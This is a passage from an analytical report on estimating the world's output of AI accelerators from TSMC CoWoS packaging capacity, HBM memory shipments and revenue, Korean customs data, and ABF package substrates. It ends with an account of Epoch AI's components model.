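Most of the movement probably reflects changes in TSMC's plans, so 88,000 may have been a fair estimate of what the company planned in June 2025. Once a year has ended, the plans no longer matter and the estimates vary much less. The true figure for 2025 could still lie outside the estimates' range of 7 percent either way, because many of the reports repeat one another and the rest tend to rely on the same equipment makers, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

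TSMC's revenue allows a rough check on the number of wafers (this calculation does not come from a source). Advanced packaging brought in about $12.5 billion in 2025. TrendForce's April report puts the price of processing a CoWoS wafer at about $10,000, while Epoch AI assumes $12,000 for CoWoS-S and $17,000 for CoWoS-L. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives between 735,000 and 1.25 million wafers. The actual number of CoWoS wafers should be lower, because the revenue includes other packaging methods, such as InFO, which TSMC uses in high volume for phones. The check is consistent with an estimate of 645,000 wafers, but also with 500,000 or 700,000.

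An inspector could estimate capacity growth better from suppliers' delivery records for packaging tools. Chen reports lead times of at least seven to nine months for these tools, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gave about eight months in October 2026. TSMC can't add lines faster than the tools arrive, so these records would show roughly when capacity grew, and the analyst would no longer need to assume that it grew in a straight line.

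### Work done by other packagers

In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast a world total of 1.313 million wafers for 2026, 28 percent of it "CoWoS-like" packaging by companies other than TSMC. The other 72 percent comes to 945,000 wafers, which is almost exactly TSMC's total for the year if its capacity rises steadily from 70,000 to 88,000 wafers a month.

Ten months later, TrendForce relayed a projection of about 1.3 million for 2026 that covered TSMC alone. The later figure is more than a third higher for the same company, so the two do not confirm each other, though a reader comparing them could easily think they were independent estimates that agreed.

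Adding the capacity of contract packagers (OSATs) to TSMC's can count some accelerators twice, because different companies can do different stages of CoWoS. For example, if TSMC joins the dies and memory to the interposer and an OSAT mounts the result on its substrate, the same accelerator uses capacity at both companies. A similar error occurs if a foundry's figure includes interposer wafers that it sells to an OSAT for assembly.

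TrendForce reported in June 2026 that OSAT partners would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month to TSMC's 120,000 to 140,000, for an industry total of nearly 200,000. The ranges add up to between 170,000 and 200,000, so the reported total is near the high end. The report does not separate OSAT lines that do all of the packaging from lines that only finish TSMC's work. If all of the partners' lines only finished TSMC's work, the number of accelerators would depend on TSMC's capacity alone.

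Leaving out the OSATs is also a mistake. DIGITIMES estimated that about 8 percent of high-end cloud accelerators would use CoWoS-like packaging in 2025. It said Amkor had orders from Nvidia, and the Chinese company SJ Semiconductor had orders from Huawei. AsiaAI.FYI describes further overflow to Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC in 2026. The safest way to avoid both errors is to count each accelerator at one stage, preferably when its dies are attached to the interposer, and to ask every company that performs that stage.

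### Utilization

No public record shows how much of the time the CoWoS lines are running. The best evidence is Epoch AI's estimate that the four American designers used 87 percent of 2025 capacity. If the estimates of their accelerators are right, utilization was at least roughly that high.

Reports of shortages suggest that the lines have been busy since. Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, attributes the phrase "extremely tight" to TSMC's July 2026 earnings conference, and TrendForce put the gap between demand and supply at about 20 percent in June. But lines can still stop during a packaging shortage if memory or substrates run out, and TSMC's head of advanced packaging named both as bottlenecks in August.

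The average can also hide differences between product lines. Epoch AI cites industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L supply stayed tight. An analyst who applied one utilization rate to both would have counted too many of the older accelerators and too few Blackwells.

### Yield

Nvidia's Hopper generation used CoWoS-S, as did chips from AMD, Google and Amazon. The newer CoWoS-L makes larger packages practical. In 2024, TSMC began producing a 3.5-reticle CoWoS-L and started work on a 5.5-reticle version. DIGITIMES expected CoWoS-L to make up 75 percent of TSMC's CoWoS by the last quarter of 2026.

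CoWoS-L's yields were lower at first but had largely caught up by 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026) reports that Jun He, the TSMC vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said in a talk that yields were consistently above 98 percent across several customers' AI products and as high as 99 percent in some cases. The headline slightly overstates these figures.

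At that level, yield hardly affects the count. Assuming 95 percent when the true yield is 98 makes the count about 3 percent too low. But these are TSMC's own figures for a mature process, and they aren't a safe guide to yields on the first Blackwells. If the yield in an early quarter was 85 percent, assuming 98 would overstate that quarter's accelerator count by 15 percent.

### How the uncertainties combine

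If every CoWoS wafer in 2025 had carried 16 two-die packages, TSMC would have made 7.9 million accelerators with 600,000 wafers, 87 percent utilization and a 95 percent yield. With 690,000 wafers, full utilization and a 99 percent yield, it would have made 10.9 million. Not every wafer carried such packages, so the calculation only illustrates the size of the errors.

The mix of products can matter just as much. If a quarter of those wafers had carried H100-sized packages instead, at 32 to a wafer, the average would rise from 16 packages to 20 and every count would rise by 25 percent. TSMC's packaging records would show the mix, but outsiders have to infer it from sales or count a part whose number per accelerator varies less.

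## How are HBM shipments turned into a number of accelerators?

Counting accelerators from HBM stacks is less sensitive to the mix of models than counting them from CoWoS wafers. Between the H100 and the B300, the number of packages per CoWoS wafer fell by half, while the number of stacks per accelerator rose from five to eight. An analyst who mistook every B300 for an H100 would overstate the number of accelerators by 100 percent when counting from wafers and by 60 percent when counting from stacks.

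Suppliers rarely publish the number of HBM stacks they ship. HBM figures come in four units, and only a stack count can be divided directly by the number of stacks per accelerator.

| Unit | Typical source | What the analyst must also know |
|---|---|---|
| Stacks | Invoices, packaging logs | Stacks per accelerator |
| Gigabytes | Suppliers' shipment figures | Gigabytes per accelerator |
| Dollars | Company revenue, customs data | Price per gigabyte and gigabytes per accelerator |
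| DRAM wafers | Reports of factory capacity | HBM's share of the wafers, dies per wafer, yields, layers per stack and stacks per accelerator |

HBM stacks differ in capacity, so a billion gigabytes could be 62.5 million of the 16 GB stacks in an H100 or 27.8 million of the 36 GB stacks in a B300. Converting dollars to gigabytes requires a price per gigabyte, which differs between generations of HBM and between customers.

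Wafers of DRAM, the type of memory chip inside an HBM stack, need the most assumptions. If each memory die fills the 11 by 11 mm that the previous section allowed for a stack, the same formula gives about 520 dies per wafer. With no losses, they would make 43 twelve-layer stacks or 65 eight-layer ones. Losses also build up with each layer. If every layer bonds correctly 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-layer stacks work, compared with 89 percent of twelve-layer ones. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from a source.)

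As with logic wafers, the analyst also has to work out which DRAM wafers carried HBM and subtract the rest. Borecraft's *Korea's HBM bet is widening the squeeze into DDR4 and back-end test*, a blog post, relays reports that HBM takes about three times the wafer capacity of DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers and PCs. At that ratio, a factory whose output is 20 percent HBM by gigabytes would use 43 percent of its wafers for HBM.

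### From one supplier's revenue to the world market

Most public estimates start from dollars. Three companies make essentially all HBM, so an analyst can estimate the world market from any one of them:

world HBM market = supplier's HBM revenue / supplier's share of the market

Epoch AI applies this mainly to SK Hynix and Micron. SK Hynix reports its DRAM revenue and said that HBM made up roughly 30 percent of it in the third quarter of 2024 and 40 percent in the fourth. Micron said its HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025, grew by nearly half in the third and reached almost $2 billion in the fourth. The market shares come from Counterpoint Research, a market research firm.

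For example, suppose that a supplier earned $10 billion from DRAM in a quarter, that 40 percent of this came from HBM, and that the supplier had 55 percent of the HBM market. Its HBM revenue would be $4 billion and the world market $7.3 billion. If its true share was 50 percent, the market was $8 billion, and if it was 60 percent, the market was $6.7 billion. (These numbers are also illustrative.)

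Micron's figures are more direct than SK Hynix's because they don't have to be multiplied by a rounded percentage. But Micron is a smaller supplier, so an error in its market share has a larger effect on the estimate of the total market. An error of two percentage points shifts that estimate by about 10 percent if the true share is 20 percent, and by about 3 percent if it is 60 percent. Micron's fiscal quarters also end about a month before calendar quarters do.

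This method is also partly circular. Counterpoint must already have estimated the world total to state a supplier's share, so dividing the supplier's figure by that share largely gives Counterpoint's estimate back. The result is only as good as Counterpoint's knowledge of the suppliers that disclose less.

The table gives Epoch AI's resulting estimates of the world HBM market.

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
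|---|---|---|
| First | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Second | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Third | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Fourth | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Year | $18.4 billion | $35.1 billion |

Micron put the HBM market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, and Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI checked its quarterly figures against these totals, so the close match is not independent confirmation. Epoch AI has more confidence in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones, though the fall in the quarterly figures at the start of 2025 matches reports that HBM shipments shrank.

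### What the suppliers have disclosed in 2026

The 2024 percentages are no longer reliable because the price of ordinary memory has risen sharply. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that SK Hynix's revenue reached 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than four times its revenue a year earlier. The company credited the new HBM4 generation and a sharp rise in sales of server memory. Multiplying its DRAM revenue by 40 percent would count some of the growth in ordinary memory revenue as HBM revenue.

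Korean export data give an idea of how far the share may have moved. According to SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026), a monthly collection of trade data, the value of South Korea's HBM exports in April 2026 was 187 percent higher than a year earlier, while DRAM exports were 340 percent higher. A supplier that had earned 40 percent of its DRAM revenue from HBM and grew at those rates would now earn about 30 percent from it, even though its HBM revenue had nearly tripled. (This calculation does not come from a source.)

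SK Hynix has disclosed more about its product mix. It expected HBM4 to overtake its predecessor, HBM3E, in both shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026. It also told investors that it had settled the volume and price of next year's HBM with its main customers, as 董 reports in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call. Those contracts would be a far better source than revenue, since they must specify a quantity.

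Borecraft describes the other two suppliers' factory plans. Samsung is expanding its P3 plant toward 115,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and Micron is turning a Taiwanese fab into a packaging line. Neither plan gives an amount of HBM, and the subtraction problem also applies to P3's wafers.

The Korean export figures allow a rough update of the world total. If the whole market grew by 187 percent from Epoch AI's $7.9 billion for the second quarter of 2025, it reached about $23 billion in the second quarter of 2026. This assumes that April was typical and that Micron, whose HBM doesn't come from Korea, grew as fast as its competitors. The estimate is of spending, and higher prices may explain much of the increase.

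### From dollars to accelerators

To convert a market total *D* into a limit on the number of accelerators, an analyst divides by the price per gigabyte *p* and the gigabytes per accelerator *g*:

accelerators ≤ *D* / (*p* × *g*)

The price is the hardest input to find. TrendForce sells estimates of average HBM prices, market shares and wafer capacity in its *DRAMeXchange Market Intelligence Service*, which costs $25,000 a year. Epoch AI gives $12 to $15 per gigabyte for HBM2E, an older generation that Samsung shipped to China in 2024.

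The price of HBM3E can be estimated by subtracting the other costs of an H200 from the $3,480 that Epoch AI estimates it costs to make. The steps below do not come from a source. A 5 nm wafer costs about $17,500 and fits about 63 H200-sized dies. If 50 to 85 percent of them work, each good die costs $330 to $560. Packaging costs about $375 to $415, based on a $12,000 CoWoS-S wafer that holds 29 to 32 packages. Epoch AI allows $250 to $800 for other parts, depending on the accelerator. That leaves roughly $1,700 to $2,500 for 141 GB of memory, or $12 to $18 per gigabyte.

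The next table shows what $35 billion would have bought in 2025 at those prices if all of it had gone into B300s, which have eight 36 GB stacks each.

| Price per gigabyte | Gigabytes | Stacks | B300s at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 2.92 billion | 81 million | 10.1 million |
| $15 | 2.33 billion | 65 million | 8.1 million |
| $18 | 1.94 billion | 54 million | 6.8 million |

Only the $12 row can serve as a ceiling, because the other two would be too low if HBM were cheaper than assumed. Even that row leaves out memory that buyers still had from 2024. The previous section's calculation from CoWoS wafers gave 7.9 million to 10.9 million accelerators for a year in which every package had two dies. The two ranges overlap, so they are consistent, but they are so wide that the agreement is only weak evidence for either.

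### Memory per accelerator

The memory actually went into many different models. An H100 has 80 GB and a B300 has 288 GB, so the same amount of memory would supply 3.6 times as many H100s as B300s. Nvidia's spending on HBM almost tripled from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, partly because each new accelerator needed more memory. An analyst who ignored the increase in memory per accelerator would overestimate the growth in the number of accelerators.

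The error can be large even within one generation. Epoch AI estimates that B300s made up 63 percent of Nvidia's unit sales in the last quarter of 2025. If the rest were B200s, the average accelerator had about 252 GB of HBM. An analyst who divided total gigabytes by the B200's 192 GB would get a count 32 percent too high. Dividing total stacks by eight would give the correct count, because both models have eight stacks.

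The rise in memory per accelerator may now slow or partly reverse. SK Hynix confirmed in October 2026 that some customers were reducing the number of layers in their stacks, and 董 cites press reports that Nvidia was moving some of its HBM4 from twelve layers to eight. The company explained this as a way to get more stacks from the same total capacity, and so build more accelerators while HBM is scarce. For example, 96 memory dies make 8 twelve-layer stacks or 12 eight-layer stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator, that is enough for one accelerator or one and a half. An analyst who counts gigabytes or DRAM wafers and assumes twelve layers when the stacks have eight would miss a third of the accelerators.

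SK Hynix added that higher-capacity dies, planned for the next version, HBM4E, would make up for much of the lost memory. These dies would raise the gigabytes per accelerator again without changing the number of stacks. The company also said that the additional stacks need more base dies, the controller dies at the bottom of each stack. Each stack has exactly one base die, so a record of the base dies used would give a limit on the number of stacks, regardless of how many layers they had.

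### Memory bought early

Buyers have had good reasons to stock up on HBM during a shortage. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of the company's inventory to data-center GPUs. If HBM made up 30 to 70 percent of the raw materials for them, as Epoch AI assumes, Nvidia had $0.8 billion to $2.1 billion of memory waiting for assembly. At $15 per gigabyte, that is enough for 185,000 to 490,000 B300s. (The conversion does not come from a source.)

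This stock is only 2 to 6 percent of the 2025 market, but Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of it arrived in the last quarter, when that portion would have been 5 to 13 percent of all HBM sold. The error shrinks over several years, because buyers eventually use the memory and only the change in their stock affects the count.

Other companies' HBM stocks are harder to estimate. AMD's raw materials rose from about $350 million to $909 million during 2025, and an unknown part of that was HBM for accelerators. Google and Amazon leave manufacturing to partners, so their balance sheets don't show the memory. Epoch AI leaves their stocks out but acknowledges they could be substantial. Chinese buyers also stockpiled HBM before American export controls took effect at the end of 2024.

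An inspector could deal with most of this by counting the stacks in the packagers' and designers' warehouses at the start and end of a period.

### Prices in the 2026 shortage

In 2025, an analyst could assume a steady price for each generation of HBM without much error. Some forecasters even expected prices to fall. According to GII Korea's listing for a TrendForce report, a price war over HBM3E would intensify as suppliers competed for market share.

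Since then, memory of all kinds has become scarce. SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by a percentage in the high twenties in the third quarter of 2026, after a similar rise in the second. The company also charges more for HBM4 than for HBM3E. Mujtaba reports in *Korea's DRAM & NAND Export Statistics Show Massive Bump In Prices* that HBM prices in Korean trade data jumped by 19 percent in one month that spring. An analyst who divided that month's sales by the previous month's price would have overstated the gigabytes sold by 19 percent.

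Over a year, the possible error is much larger. If HBM exports are worth 187 percent more than a year earlier, they contain 187 percent more gigabytes if prices stayed the same, but only 91 percent more if prices rose by half. These price changes are hypothetical, but they show that 2026 revenue is a poor guide to output without a price for the same months.

HBM prices may have risen more slowly than those of other memory. HBM's export value grew less than DRAM's, and SK Hynix expects the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM to narrow considerably in 2027 because new HBM prices are higher. Applying ordinary DRAM's price rise to HBM would therefore probably make the gigabyte count for 2026 too low. Long-term contracts also mean that customers can pay different prices at the same time, which an average price doesn't show.

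### Do customs data identify HBM?

HBM usually crosses a border between the memory factory and the packaging line, so customs data seem useful for filling gaps in suppliers' disclosures. *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026) describes the main route. Exporters declare the figures to a government, and the data are available monthly.

However, the Korean export category that analysts use includes mobile memory as well as HBM. It covers multi-chip packages (MCPs), a term that usually refers to both, according to KED Global's *SK Hynix's HBM exports plummet, now susceptible to seasonal demand* (2025). South Korea was already exporting large amounts of MCPs before the AI boom. Exports reached $2.54 billion in March 2021, according to Asia Business Daily's *Strong Semiconductor Exports in March... Expecting SSD Export Turnaround*, which describes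 MCPs as parts for smartphones and tablets. Some publications label their figures HBM. For instance, The Korea Times' *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026) relays a Bank of Korea report that lists HBM separately from DRAM. If such figures come from the MCP category, they also include mobile memory.

Analysts try to isolate HBM by looking at where the packages come from and where they go. KED Aicel, a Korean data service, tracks exports from the areas around each company's factories. It put MCP exports from SK Hynix's plants at $1.29 billion in January 2025, down 30 percent from December. South Korea's MCP exports to Taiwan fell by 51 percent in the same month, from $2.03 billion to $994 million. These drops support the 13 percent fall in Epoch AI's estimates for early 2025, although they are much larger. Monthly figures can swing much more than quarterly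 ones, and January also had fewer working days.

The totals are plausible. Gulf Today's *Koreas memory chip exports to Taiwan up 225 in H1* (2024) puts South Korea's exports of all memory chips to Taiwan at $4.26 billion in the first half of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the world HBM market was $6 billion in those months. Taiwan's share of HBM could well have been about 70 percent, but it could also have been much lower, because the export figure includes ordinary memory.

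Taiwan's import data are even less specific in the form that analysts use. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook Sample* (2026) treats Taiwan's imports of all Korean memory as an indicator of HBM use at TSMC, and reports that these imports were up 92 percent year over year in mid-2025. It also cites Taiwan's memory imports as a sign of rising server production. Both interpretations may be right, but servers need a lot of ordinary memory, so HBM can't account for the whole increase.

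The destination of HBM shipments is also becoming a less reliable guide to accelerator production. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Korean HBM shipments had shifted sharply from Taiwan toward Malaysia. SemiAnalysis had already linked growing memory exports to Malaysia with Intel's packaging plant there. An analyst who counted only shipments to Taiwan would mistake the shift for a fall in accelerator production. Trade data can also miss memory that never crosses a border, such as any HBM that Micron finishes in Taiwan and sends to TSMC.

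The total weight of chip exports doesn't show how many HBM stacks were shipped, so using weight doesn't get around the problem of prices. TrendForce's *South Korea Chip Export Volume Falls Yet Revenue Surges* (2026) reports that Korean chip exports in April 2026 weighed 11.9 percent less than a year earlier but were worth 173.5 percent more, so their value per kilogram had roughly tripled. TrendForce links this to demand for light, valuable chips such as HBM, while SemiAnalysis attributes similar figures for memory mainly to higher prices. SemiAnalysis' explanation seems better, because ordinary DRAM and flash memory both grew faster in value than HBM did.

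Goldman Sachs estimated SK Hynix's undisclosed HBM volumes from imports of Japanese chemicals bound for Icheon, where the company has a plant, according to StockHub's *AI-Driven Export Surprise and the Return of K-Semiconductors* (2026). These imports could show whether production is rising, but converting liters of chemicals into a number of stacks would require knowing how much each stack uses.

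The customs declarations may contain a better figure, the number of units shipped. Treayo's *What is the Korea import tariff for HS 8542321030 (Flash memory)?* lists South Korea's tariff code for flash memory as requiring quantities in both units and kilograms. If exporters declare MCPs the same way, the customs service has a count that combines HBM stacks with phone memory packages. It could separate many of them by exporter, consignee and value per unit. At the prices worked out above, a 36 GB stack cost about $430 to $650 in 2025.

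## Do package substrates give an independent count?

Counting accelerators from CoWoS wafers or HBM requires a conversion that varies by accelerator model. Substrates might not need one, because each accelerator normally has a single substrate, however many dies or memory stacks it carries. A count of accelerator substrates shipped in a year would therefore be close to a count of accelerators. However, most public substrate figures are in money or area, and those in pieces include substrates for PCs and other products.

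### How manufacturers build a substrate

An interposer's connections are too close together for a server's circuit board. The substrate's layers of copper wiring spread them out to a spacing the board can handle and bring power to the chip.

Manufacturers start with a core, a stiff sheet of glass cloth set in resin. They press insulating film onto both sides, drill tiny holes through it with a laser, plate copper wiring on top and repeat the process. The usual film is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF), from a Japanese company better known for food seasoning, and the industry calls the finished parts ABF substrates. A newsletter writer, nikhs, in *ABF*, compares six layers for a PC with twenty for AI, and says that an AI substrate takes 18 or more passes through these steps. Losses build up with each layer, as in an HBM stack. At 99 percent per layer, 94 percent of six-layer substrates would work,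 but only 82 percent of twenty-layer ones. (These yields are illustrative.)

Heat is the other difficulty. Silicon expands by about 3 parts per million for each degree Celsius. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno USA's brochure *Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF)* (2021) gives 39 parts per million for one grade of film and 20 for two others. Warming from 30 to 150 °C would lengthen a free 50 mm strip of the first grade by 0.23 mm, a strip of the others by 0.12 mm, and a strip of silicon by 0.02 mm. In a large package, that mismatch can bend the substrate. Ibiden's president, Koji Kawashima, explains in Yomiuri's *Ibiden Shifting Gears to Meet AI Demand, Says President* that even slight warping causes poor electrical connections during assembly and lowers the yield.

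Manufacturers limit the warping by using a low-expansion glass cloth called T-glass in the core. According to TrendForce's *Nittobo Reportedly Plans 2028 Next-Gen T-Glass* (2026), T-glass expands by 2.8 parts per million, almost the same as silicon.

### Who makes substrates and their materials

Few companies can make large, flat substrates with this many layers. Japan's Ibiden is the largest supplier for AI servers. SEMIVISION (2024), in *AI Server Build-up Substrate Industry Market Share and Trend*, put Ibiden's share of that market at 85 percent in 2023 and Taiwan's Unimicron's at 10 percent. It forecast that Ibiden's share would fall to 55 percent by 2026 as Unimicron's rose. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Supplier Ibiden Bets $12.5 Billion on AI Chip Substrates*, writes that Ibiden is believed to hold more than half of the market for AI-server and data-center substrates. That fits the forecast,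 but neither figure measures the 2026 market, and no current figure for Unimicron's share was found.

The market for all ABF substrates is less concentrated. I-Connect007, a trade publication, reports an estimate by Taiwan's circuit-board association and a research institute that the market was worth $7.72 billion in 2025. Taiwanese companies together had 41.3 percent of it.

The materials come from even fewer suppliers. TrendForce (2025) reported that Ajinomoto has more than 95 percent of the market for the film in GPU and CPU substrates, though this seems to be the company's own figure. Nittobo, another Japanese company, makes about 90 percent of the world's T-glass. Its share may fall. DIGITIMES reported in April 2026 that Asahi Kasei was entering the market, and CENS reports that Taiwan Glass is expanding from four high-grade production lines to twelve.

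### One substrate per accelerator

If packagers start with *N* accelerator substrates and a share *y* of them end up in working accelerators, the count is *N* × *y*. With a yield of 98 percent, a million substrates make 980,000 accelerators, whether they are H100s or B300s. Confusing the two models can double a count based on CoWoS wafers, but it would not change a count based on substrates.

Counting substrates also avoids two problems with packaging records. Huawei's 910C has one substrate whether it has one interposer or two, so the number of interposers doesn't affect the count. And when TSMC and a contract packager share the packaging work, only one of them attaches the substrate, so an analyst wouldn't count the accelerator twice.

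The figures would also come from different companies. A mistake in an estimate of TSMC's capacity or SK Hynix's prices would not affect a count of Ibiden's substrate shipments, so agreement between the two counts would be evidence that both were right.

Each package design needs its own substrate wiring, so the substrate manufacturer knows which orders are for accelerators. But an analyst who had only Ibiden's order book would have to divide Ibiden's count by its market share to get a world total. If Ibiden shipped a million accelerator substrates and had 55 percent of the market, the world total would be 1.82 million. If its share could be anywhere from 50 to 60 percent, the total could be anywhere from 1.67 million to 2 million.

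### What the public figures measure

There appears to be no published count of accelerators based on substrate records. SemiAnalysis began tracking substrate production in May 2026 but did not convert the figures into a count of accelerators. According to Webull's *Demand for GPU packaging substrates soars, Nvidia Blackwell's path to barbaric expansion*, Bank of America's analysts did the reverse, using expected demand for AI chips to forecast demand for substrates.

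The table lists the main public figures and what an analyst would still need to know.

| Figure | Unit | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's substrate production | Pieces | Accelerators' share |
| Japan's substrate production | Dollars and square meters | Accelerators' share and the size or price of each substrate |
| Ibiden's capacity | Area relative to 2024 | The 2024 level, accelerators' share and substrate size |
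| Ibiden's production load | Index relative to 2024 | The 2024 level and the work per substrate |
| Substrate makers' revenue | Yen or dollars | Accelerators' share and prices |
| Ajinomoto's electronic-materials sales | Yen | Film's share, its price, and the area and layers of each substrate |

Taiwan's production figures count pieces, which is the right unit, but they include every kind of substrate. SemiAnalysis found that the number of pieces was roughly flat because PCs account for most of the volume, while expensive substrates for data-center chips raised the average price. An analyst could not have detected the AI boom from the number of pieces alone.

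Area has the same problem as CoWoS wafers. A square meter is enough for at most 204 substrates measuring 70 by 70 mm, or 100 measuring 100 by 100 mm. SemiMedia's *Ibiden to boost AI chip substrate output, rules out U.S. production* (2025) reports that Ibiden planned to increase its capacity, measured by area, by 150 percent between 2024 and 2027. If the average substrate grew from the smaller size to the larger over those years, the company could make only about 23 percent more of them. (The sizes are hypothetical.)

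Ibiden's production load is no easier to convert into a substrate count, because extra layers presumably add to the load without adding substrates. Zafar, in *Agentic AI Is Pulling CPUs Back Into the Spotlight*, puts the load at 1.8 times its 2024 level in 2026 and 2.4 times in 2028.

More detailed official statistics might not help, because governments often withhold figures that would reveal one company's business. METI, Japan's economy ministry, withholds data that come from only one or two firms, according to a note to *Actual figures*, its production data. If METI created a category for accelerator substrates, it could end up withholding the figures because Ibiden dominates the market.

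### Processors and network chips on the same lines

Revenue figures also mix accelerators with other products. Ibiden sells package substrates for AI servers, general-purpose servers and PCs, and its annual report puts them all in one electronics segment. Envalith, which summarizes company filings, gives the segment's sales as ¥243.3 billion in the year to March 2026.

The company then raised its electronics forecast for the following year from ¥310 billion to ¥330 billion. According to Zafar, the increase came from general-purpose servers, which need CPU substrates, and from switch chips for networks. The extra ¥20 billion is about $127 million. If an analyst assumed that it came from accelerator substrates costing $200 each, the count would include about 630,000 accelerators that didn't exist. (The price is hypothetical.)

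Subtracting other products from the market total would run into the same problem as it does with logic wafers. At $200 each, substrates for the 4.5 million accelerators that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2025 would have cost $900 million, or about 12 percent of the ABF substrate market. A 5 percent error in the market total would make the count of Nvidia's accelerators wrong by 43 percent. Even at $400 each, the share would be 23 percent and the error 21 percent. Counting all designers' accelerators would raise the share, but probably not to the 90 percent that accelerators account for in HBM.

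Counterpoint Research expected substrate makers to raise prices by 3 to 5 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026, which would lift revenue by 6 to 10 percent with no increase in shipments. In October, Ibiden kept its fiscal 2027 sales forecast at ¥650 billion but raised its profit forecast because it expected higher prices and a more profitable product mix, according to Quartr's *Ibiden Q2 2027 earnings summary* (2026).

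### Film and glass cloth

Despite Ajinomoto's dominance, its film sales are not a reliable substitute for the substrate makers' records, because the amount of film in a substrate depends on its area and number of layers. A twenty-layer substrate uses more than three times as much film as a six-layer one of the same size. TrendForce's *2026 T-Glass Supply Shortages* (2026) reports that the substrates for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators are much larger than the previous generation's and have more layers.

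Ajinomoto's electronic-materials sales grew by 31 percent to ¥100.7 billion in its latest fiscal year, according to TrendForce (2026). Larger substrates could account for much of that growth. DIGITIMES's *Ajinomoto raises ABF substrate film prices 30%* reports that the company planned to raise film prices by 30 percent in the third quarter of 2026, which would make later sales even harder to interpret.

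Glass cloth is another step removed from the finished accelerator. Tom's Hardware reports that Apple competes for it with Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so Nittobo's total would include cloth for consumer devices.

Glass cloth could also become a less reliable guide to the number of accelerators. Some companies are developing substrates with a core of solid glass, which is flatter and more rigid than cloth and resin. I-Connect007 reports that they are still testing the technology. An accelerator with a glass-core substrate would still have one substrate, but it might use little or no glass cloth.

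### Did substrates limit output in 2025 and 2026?

If substrates had been the scarcest part, packagers would have used them almost as soon as they arrived, and substrate shipments would have followed accelerator output closely. But a shortage can also encourage buyers to order early and build up stock, which makes shipments follow output less closely.

The film was probably not the limit. Ajinomoto said in June 2026 that it could meet demand through 2030, according to Digital Today. Quartr's *Ajinomoto (2802) Investor update summary* (2026) reports that the company could increase production by running more than one shift a day.

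The evidence of a glass-cloth shortage is much stronger. TrendForce expected no new capacity from Nittobo before mid-2027, and in June 2026 DIGITIMES expected shortages of high-end cloth to last through 2027. I-Connect007 also lists manufacturing yields and the time customers need to approve new suppliers as limits on substrate output.

Counterpoint forecast a 20 percent shortfall in substrates and no output from new plants until 2027. In May 2026, SemiAnalysis called substrates an additional bottleneck but noted that Taiwanese prices were still well below their 2022 peak. The low prices are weak evidence against a shortage of accelerator substrates, because the average price includes many cheaper products.

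A 20 percent shortfall in all ABF substrates might have reduced accelerator output by less than 20 percent, or not at all. Accelerator designers can usually outbid PC makers, so PCs could have taken most of the shortage. But the shortage could shift to PCs only to the extent that other lines could make accelerator substrates, and few companies can make them.

HBM was also in short supply in 2026, and Zeng reported in March of that year that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was still falling short. No known evidence shows that many otherwise complete accelerators were waiting for substrates. Shortages of glass cloth and substrates may have slowed growth in 2026, but the case that they set the limit in 2025 is weak.

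Buyers clearly worry about future supply. Ibiden's customers are paying part of the cost of its ¥500 billion expansion and making advance payments, according to 박 (2026), *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설*. The first of the new lines should start mass production in fiscal 2027. Ibiden has since announced a further ¥171.5 billion for GPU substrates, but Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026) gives fiscal 2030 as the start of operations. Advance payments are therefore weak evidence of how many substrates Ibiden is making now.

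### A check on the other records

Public figures on package substrates can't give a count of accelerators, or even a good check on the counts from packaging and memory records, because accelerators' share of the substrate total is too uncertain.

The manufacturers' order books would be far more useful. Ibiden's shipments of accelerator substrates, less scrap and unused stock, would set a minimum for the number of accelerators made. Setting a maximum would require the same records from every other supplier, including any in the country under inspection, and a figure for stock left over from earlier years. With all these records, substrates could give a count on their own, probably a more direct one than HBM. Until then, the estimate has to come from packaging and memory records, and an inspector can use the order books of one or two substrate makers to check whether it is too low.

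## What did the most complete reconstruction of world output find?

The fullest public reconstruction is Epoch AI's components model, which combines sales, packaging, memory and logic for 2024 and 2025. It covers accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which make up most of the world's output. It leaves out Meta, Microsoft, Huawei and several smaller designers. As of late November 2026, the data still ended with the last quarter of 2025.

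### From sales to parts

The calculation starts from the number of accelerators each company sold. Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue from computing products among the company's models, mostly using remarks from earnings calls, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. For 2025 it assumes $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or H200 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200. It uses much the same method for AMD. For Google it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which arranges the manufacture of Google's TPUs, and estimates the price from production costs and Broadcom's profit margin. It bases its figure for Trainium2, Amazon's main accelerator, on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that it had more than 1.4 million of them.

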